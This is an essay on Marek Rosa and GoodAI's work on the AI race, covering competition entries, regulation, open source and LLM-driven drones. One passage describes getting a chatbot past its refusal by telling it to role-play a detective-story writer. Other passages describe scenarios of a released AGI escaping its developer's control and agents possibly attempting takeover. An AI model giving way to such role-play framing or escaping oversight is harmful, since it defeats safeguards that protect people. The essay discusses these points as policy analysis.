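Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer, won the remaining top prize for *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race*. He was trying to build a biologically inspired AGI that people could inspect, and he believed that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, would not lead to general AI. GoodAI's announcement describes his background but not his proposal, so it doesn't show how he would have handled a developer who refused to take part.

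### A regulator run by the industry

Gordon Worley's paper on self-regulation was among the runners-up. He wanted AI developers to set up their own regulator, as advertisers, doctors and engineers have done. He published a summary, *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018), in March, while the competition was still open. The full paper, *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, explains how large the penalties would have to be.

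Suppose two companies each spend $1 trillion on AGI and the market is worth $4 trillion. If one wins, it makes a profit of $3 trillion and the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes $1 trillion. Now suppose they agree to finish together. A company that secretly races against an honest partner makes $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. If its partner is also secretly racing, the company makes $1 trillion by racing instead of losing $1 trillion. Racing is worth an extra $2 trillion either way, so the penalty must be more than $2 trillion to deter it.

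Worley proposed to reach this figure by combining contractual fines, public shaming and the forced shutdown of any AGI built outside the agreement. Inspections would show each company that the other was cooperating. He conceded that governments would probably have to enforce some of these measures. He also conceded that armed forces might be in the race too, in which case the regulator would need a partner such as the United Nations.

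That is a large concession for a paper about self-regulation. A company that never signed the contract owes no fine under it, and a company whose AGI has just given it a decisive lead may not let anyone switch the AGI off. Worley also worried that a regulator might make the industry look safer than it was. Still, he put a price on cheating, which Rosa and colleagues had not done in the Tokyo report, and the amount shows how little a voluntary pledge would matter compared with the reward for winning the race.

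The other two runners-up came from outside AI safety research. Klimek, a business consultant in Prague, submitted a framework for managing the risks of AI and AGI. Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter and novelist, and Anastasia Slabukho proposed an AI Engineers' Guild. GoodAI gives no further details of either plan. A guild could in principle put pressure on a company that refused to cooperate by persuading engineers not to work there, while a risk framework mostly helps people who have already decided to be careful.

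### After the prizes

The round did reasonably well as a search for ideas for $15,000. It attracted a screenwriter and a consultant as well as specialists, and their proposals had little in common. But some of the strongest work did not depend on the competition. Aldana thanked the professor whose Yale seminar had introduced him to the subject, and Turchin had been writing about existential risk for years. Rosa reported that the judges found no complete and robust solution.

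GoodAI gave the winners an audience at the Human-Level AI Conference that August. GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* reports that more than 500 people attended, including some from Microsoft, Facebook and Google DeepMind. Five prize winners joined a panel on the AI race with nine invited guests, among them officials from the United Nations and DARPA, the American military's research agency. None of the nine came from those three companies, which had the most power to slow the race down.

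Yampolskiy also invited entrants to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. The issue came out in 2019, and Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) reprinted its ten articles as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*. Only one article is by prize winners, a paper on global and local solutions that Turchin and Denkenberger wrote with Brian Patrick Green.

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, published on 28 September 2018, follows an imaginary company through three scenarios. In the first, the company builds an AGI with rivals close behind, releases it too early and loses control. If the AGI improves itself slowly enough, the people it has harmed may force the company into a safety consortium that regains control; otherwise, humans no longer control the future.

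In the second scenario, developers take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They may gradually learn to trust each other and form "United AI", a global organisation whose members work together on algorithms and safety. If they remain secretive, several AGIs may appear at once and fight or reach a stand-off, or the company may have the only AGI and do as it likes with it. In one version it leaves Earth without anybody noticing. In the third scenario, narrow AI gradually becomes AGI, which gives companies time to build trust and governments time to support people who lose their jobs.

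GoodAI concluded that cooperation was one of the keys to avoiding disaster, and that finding the right incentives to cooperate remained one of the biggest challenges. It had asked the public for help finding those incentives in January. The roadmap links to the winning entries and mentions self-regulation and international coordination, but none of its scenarios draws on a particular entry. The roadmap's imaginary company and traffic-light colours had already appeared in one that GoodAI drew before the Prague workshop in 2017.

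The evidence that the competition changed any developer's behaviour is even weaker. Neither Rosa nor GoodAI reported that a company had signed a pledge, joined a new body or delayed a system because of it. A call for ideas could hardly have achieved that in a few months, and Rosa described it as a first stage. He wrote that the next round would probably focus on measurable targets and test how robust the solutions were.

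That round never took place, and the Challenge ended after two rounds, although Rosa and colleagues had said before the launch that the competition could be repeated. GoodAI's later page for the Challenge lists a grants programme and the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest run by British universities. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* explains that entrants' programs attempted tests designed for animals, such as finding food and getting around obstacles.

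GoodAI could have tested robustness inexpensively by asking volunteers to play rival laboratories under Worley's rules or Aldana's agreement, telling one of them to cheat, and watching what the others did. Rosa owned a game studio, and the group in Tokyo had discussed whether simulation games could help people understand the race.

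## What has he said about pauses, regulation and monopoly since ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GoodAI had spent almost nine years looking for its own route to general AI. Its main idea was Badger, a single artificial brain made of many "experts" that ran the same neural network but had different internal states. The experts were supposed to learn new tasks by communicating with each other. In the prg.ai interview *Marek Rosa*, Rosa admitted that GoodAI had not yet proved Badger more efficient than other methods.

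ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text. In GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), Rosa said he thought it was "just a step before general AI", although it could not yet work by itself or learn from its mistakes. In another interview that January, GoodAI's *The Tipping Point* (2023), he suggested that a developer could make such a model autonomous by putting it inside a larger system with a long-term memory.

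GoodAI did something like this in a video game, using OpenAI's GPT models to control the characters' actions. If a player told a woman in the game that her husband had kissed somebody else, she might chase him with a frying pan, though no programmer had scripted it. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (April 2023), Rosa said that if his company met its ten-year deadline for general AI, it would be thanks to GPT systems "that we didn't invent".

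He also needed money, having spent his original $10 million and another $2 million to $4 million. Development cost about $2 million a year, and he was in San Francisco looking for investors who could put in $10 million to $20 million, enough for five to ten years at that rate. In 2016 he had been glad that funding GoodAI himself spared it commercial pressure, but he now said that commercialisation had been his real goal all along.

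When somebody else trains a better model, a company in this position gets a better product without paying for the training. Rosa therefore had a commercial interest in continued progress when Forbes asked him about a pause. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he had wanted general AI quickly long before he was seeking investors.

### "Downright foolish"

The interviewer asked about an open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for OpenAI to halt its development of AI. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, was addressed to every laboratory, not just OpenAI. It asked them to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GoodAI could have kept working on its game with existing models, but would have waited longer for better ones.

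Rosa called requests to slow development "downright foolish". He said that ten years of hysteria had improved nothing, and that neither six more months nor theoretical articles would help. He said developers had to create a system that worked by continuing to train AI while paying close attention to testing.

This is partly right, because some faults only show up when people use a system. Rosa had noticed that ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to hurt someone, but might do it if the user told it to imagine it was a writer working on a detective story. Researchers can learn a lot by trying such tricks on a real model.

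But during the pause the letter proposed, laboratories could still have tested plenty of real models, including GPT-4, which was a few weeks old and poorly understood. The signatories also wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. Rosa could reasonably have doubted that rival companies would manage this in six months. He instead objected that safety comes from building and testing, which is an argument against stopping all work on AI, and the letter didn't propose that.

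His impatience with theoretical articles is a little surprising, since five years earlier he had offered $15,000 in prizes for papers about the AI race. He also left out his best argument from 2017, that careless developers will win if only the careful ones wait.

### Medicines and meteors

Rosa wanted some regulation and compared it to the rules for medicines. He said that he wouldn't want to take an untested drug but that testing makes development very slow, and he feared that extreme regulation would do the same to AI.

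The comparison supports more regulation than he seemed to want. A drug company can invent new compounds as fast as it likes, but it can't sell them until trials show they are safe and effective. An equivalent rule for AI would let laboratories train models but require tests before release. Some people would lose out while they waited, as patients do, but most countries accept that loss for medicines.

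AI differs from medicines in ways that support both lighter and stricter regulation. Drug trials can last for years, and if approving an AI model took as long, most models would be obsolete by the time they were approved. But a drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, whereas an AI could harm people who never chose to use it. An AI that can act for itself might also do damage in the laboratory, before any release test.

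Rosa was much less worried about extinction. He said AI was as unlikely to kill everybody as a meteor was, but gave no calculation. The impact that killed the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, and if something that size arrives once in 100 million years, the chance in any given century is about one in a million. Nobody has a comparable record for AI smarter than people. Rosa may have meant only that the danger was small, but one in a million is a very demanding standard of safety, and the risk from AI, unlike the risk from meteors, could grow as companies invest in it.

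He then weakened the comparison by saying that GoodAI's own agent could "inadvertently decide to do something dangerous", and that nobody would have a chance of controlling billions of such agents. He was reassured because the agents were slow, could not learn from experience, and ran inside a game, where their mistakes did little harm. His staff could watch the agents in real time in case one tried to take over the world.

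These were sensible reasons to be calm about GoodAI's game in April 2023, but weaker reasons to be calm about AI in general, because most described shortcomings that developers were trying to fix. Rosa expected agents to get faster, and he wanted his own agents to have long-term memories. He also said a faster agent without controls could be more dangerous.

Unemployment worried him more. He said AI might do most jobs faster and more cheaply, and companies might not even need human owners, with "brutal effects on society". In January he had sounded more relaxed, comparing someone who refused to use AI to a farmer who refused to use a tractor. But a tractor needs a driver, and if an AI can do the whole job, learning to use it doesn't protect the worker. Rosa had asked in the same interview why anyone would employ a person when a machine was cheaper.

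### A society to prevent monopoly

In his 2023 interviews, Rosa said little about the second of his two pitfalls, that a few people would keep the benefits of AI. He said in January that only OpenAI had a system like ChatGPT, and that "we're all praying that OpenAI doesn't shut it down". He expected open-source developers to catch up within a few years and make the technology as ordinary as electricity. He was right that they would catch up with the ChatGPT of January 2023, since by 2024 people could download models that were about as good, but by then the leading companies had better ones.

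He returned to monopoly in May 2024. Rosa (2024), in *Society for Resilient Civilization*, proposed an open movement that anyone could join, part think-tank and part practical organisation. It had three objectives:

- to stop a few organisations from monopolising AI for selfish ends;
- to make sure that people benefit from technology, both individually and as a society;
- to design civilisation as a robust "program", with policies as extensions that people could experiment with.

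The third objective comes from software. Programmers keep a stable version of a program and try out changes in separate copies, or branches. Rosa explained in the sequel, *What Makes A Resilient Civilization?* (2024), that a society could test new policies in "experimental branches" in the same way. This is a good way to try out a school timetable or a local tax. It is less suited to powerful AI, because a dangerous system built in one country might not stay there, and the world has no separate stable version to return to.

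In the manifesto, Rosa wrote that important AI projects, public or private, should have "independent controlling mechanisms" to guarantee that their AI is beneficial and to prevent monopoly. This goes further than the Tokyo report, which relied mainly on trust and warned against overregulation. Rosa did not say who would exercise this control or what powers they would have.

A month later, in the sequel, Rosa rejected "banning, over-regulating, or limiting AI or any technology". That is hard to reconcile with a controller that can guarantee anything, because it would need the power to stop dangerous projects, and stopping a project limits AI. Perhaps he meant to reject only general limits on the technology and would accept limits on particular projects. That position would be coherent, and close to how governments treat medicines, but he didn't state it.

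He had a specific complaint about Europe. The manifesto warned that "well-meant" data protection rules could discriminate against people by denying them useful technology. *Society for the Resilient Civilization*, GoodAI's copy of the text, gives Google's Gemini as the example in its references, which list it as unavailable in the European Union because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Europeans do lose something if they can't use a tool that Americans have. But the law regulates what companies do with personal data and doesn't ban chatbots, so any company that would rather stay away than comply is partly responsible.

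On jobs, Rosa now asked for "robust strategies for societal transition", so that people would benefit from AI while it replaced their work. He didn't say whether this meant retraining, a guaranteed income or shares in AI companies. These would distribute power very differently, since a displaced worker with a state income would still have no say in how the AI is run. His colleague Afanasjeva (2025) later suggested in *Authenticity Economy* that people would keep paying for things with a human story or connection behind them. The idea was hers rather than Rosa's, and such demand might provide work for some displaced workers.

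### What open source can and can't spread

The manifesto's most practical remedy for monopoly was support for open-source projects. A company that rents an AI model over the internet, as GoodAI did, depends on its supplier, which can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and no supplier can switch it off.

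Open source spreads access to a model more than it spreads the ability to make the next one. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and its owner can publish an older version while keeping the newest private. If the race is winner-takes-all, a monopoly over the newest system is the one that matters, and open source would prevent it only if the leaders published their best work or open projects stayed close behind.

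Publishing weights also makes misuse harder to control. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, block a user and fix a fault for everybody at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Rosa's worry about billions of uncontrollable agents applies even more if thousands of strangers run them on their own machines.

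Rosa told CzechCrunch that he found OpenAI's efforts to block bad outputs "in a way" detrimental, because getting the model to produce them was fun and didn't mean he would act on them. Nearly everyone who does this wouldn't act on them either, but the restrictions exist for the few who would.

His answer in 2024 was to put "maximal effort" into beneficial AI tools, so that society could withstand the "negative outliers" that would naturally occur. This could work well against fraud or spam, because better filters can keep the damage tolerable. It fails if one outlier can do something irreversible, such as releasing a deadly virus. Turchin and Denkenberger saw the same weakness in their own network of AIs. Independent checks before a developer publishes a model's weights would reduce this risk, but Rosa did not connect his two proposals in this way.

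### Resilience without a measure

Rosa wanted people to judge every policy by whether it made civilisation more resilient and maximised its future options. He described resilience as a matter of adaptability, diversity and balance, as in an ecosystem. He said that developing the metrics would be one of the Society's first tasks.

The sequel appeared in June as promised, but its section on metrics consists of two questions: how well a policy prepares society for future challenges, and whether it preserves or increases future possibilities. The sequel includes no scale for either and no way to weigh one against the other.

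Without these, the test can support opposite conclusions, including some that Rosa rejects. A six-month pause keeps most options open because developers can start again afterwards. Publishing a powerful model is permanent, and human extinction would end every option. By this standard, a pause looks rather good. Someone who favours speed could reply that a patient who dies waiting for an AI-designed cure has no options left either. Settling the matter would require a metric for how much risk a given number of cures is worth, and Rosa's two questions don't provide one.

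The sequel also called optimism a pillar of resilience and said a resilient society "avoids fear and pessimism". Optimism may help people build things, but making it part of a test for policies prejudges the result, because someone who reports a serious danger would count as making society less resilient even if the danger were real.

The manifesto also announced a first workshop, "A Roadmap for Resilient Civilization". In October 2024, GoodAI's *Civilisational Resilience* (2024) described the company's first public meeting on the subject at its Prague office. Rosa and Sára Polak gave a presentation there and joined a discussion about whether AI could shape future models of governance. GoodAI didn't call this meeting the roadmap workshop, and the topic was different. GoodAI also set up a website for the project.

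In August 2026, GoodAI summarised a post called "The Society of AI Persons" by saying that the path to a resilient civilisation is through the "co-evolution of humans and AIs". The summary is unsigned, so it expresses the company's view and not necessarily Rosa's.

### Drones that nobody is flying

By then GoodAI's main product was no longer a game. It indefinitely closed AI People, the game with the unscripted characters, in April 2025. That November, Rosa (2025) announced in *Prometheus* that four engineers had built two prototype drones in four months and that GoodAI was turning the project into a separate business. He was looking for a chief executive who could raise its first round of outside investment.

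An LLM makes the drone's decisions. It receives a goal and a written description of what the camera sees, then outputs a command such as "take off" or "move to this point", which separate software on the drone carries out. In the 2025 prototype, the LLM ran on remote computers. Rosa wanted to put it on board so that a swarm could search a building without a pilot, satellite navigation or a radio signal. According to GoodAI, a drone flew through a window, smoke and narrow corridors in April 2026, guided only by a few mouse clicks.

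A drone that can operate without a signal is useful for firefighters, who could send it in before a person. But nobody can watch or stop it while it has no signal, which removes one of the safeguards that reassured Rosa in 2023, when his staff could watch an agent in real time and see if it was doing something dangerous. The danger is small for now because a prototype with a short flight time will soon run out of power. A better drone would need safeguards on board.

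Rosa named fire brigades and industrial inspectors among the partners he wanted, and listed "defense and logistics in contested or jammed environments" among the possible uses. GoodAI planned to begin with rescue, inspection and mapping, move into defence and medical logistics later, and license its software to other drone makers. None of this amounts to building a weapon, but soldiers as well as rescuers can use a drone that follows one of Rosa's sample instructions, which was to search the second floor and find any people.

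In 2017, Rosa warned that cheap drones able to choose their own targets would widen wars and help terrorists. By 2023, he hoped GoodAI's work would "help democratize drone technology". Making a technology cheaper and easier to use also spreads it to the people he had warned about. His announcement doesn't explain how GoodAI would stop a customer or licensee from adding a weapon.

Otherwise, Rosa's public diary was mostly about making things. In mid-2025, he wrote about game design, team leadership, why AI agents fail at programming and whether $100 a day was too much to spend on AI coding. The 3 September 2026 entry in *Marek’s Dev Diary* (2026) covered electrical cables and computer-controlled enemies that alert their allies in Space Engineers 2.

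### From a pause to pacing

That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Czech Radio's *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026) reported his warning that people might not understand advanced new systems or be able to control them.

Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. At the end of November, The Next Web reported a related proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Under it, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show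 adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Rosa's objections in 2023 were to a different proposal, so they don't show what he thinks of these proposals. He said a six-month pause "will not solve anything" because progress on safety requires working systems. That argument is weaker against Amodei's plan, which would give outside testers working systems to examine. The plan also resembles the medicine rules that Rosa was half willing to accept. Each proposed wait is shorter than the pause he dismissed, although three of them would add up to six to nine months.

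The wait would also come at an important point, because Amodei proposes to stop and check between steps of the repeated self-improvement that Rosa imagined in 2015. But a government that can block training is plainly "limiting AI", which Rosa rejected in 2024. Anyone who accepts both his medicine comparison and his sequel would have to decide which matters more.

The Czech science journalist Petr Koubský was sceptical of the September call. He told Czech Radio that the safety risks were clear, but he thought stock-market plans had motivated Amodei's warning. He also expected that American companies would not agree among themselves, let alone with China. His point about motives is fair, but it also applies to Rosa, whose company gained from faster progress in 2023.

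Koubský's doubts about agreement are a bigger problem for the OpenAI proposal, which depends on laboratories accepting common limits. A law like the one Amodei wants would bind American companies whether or not they agreed, but it would not bind Chinese ones. The United States would therefore have to reach an agreement with China or accept that its own developers might slow down alone.
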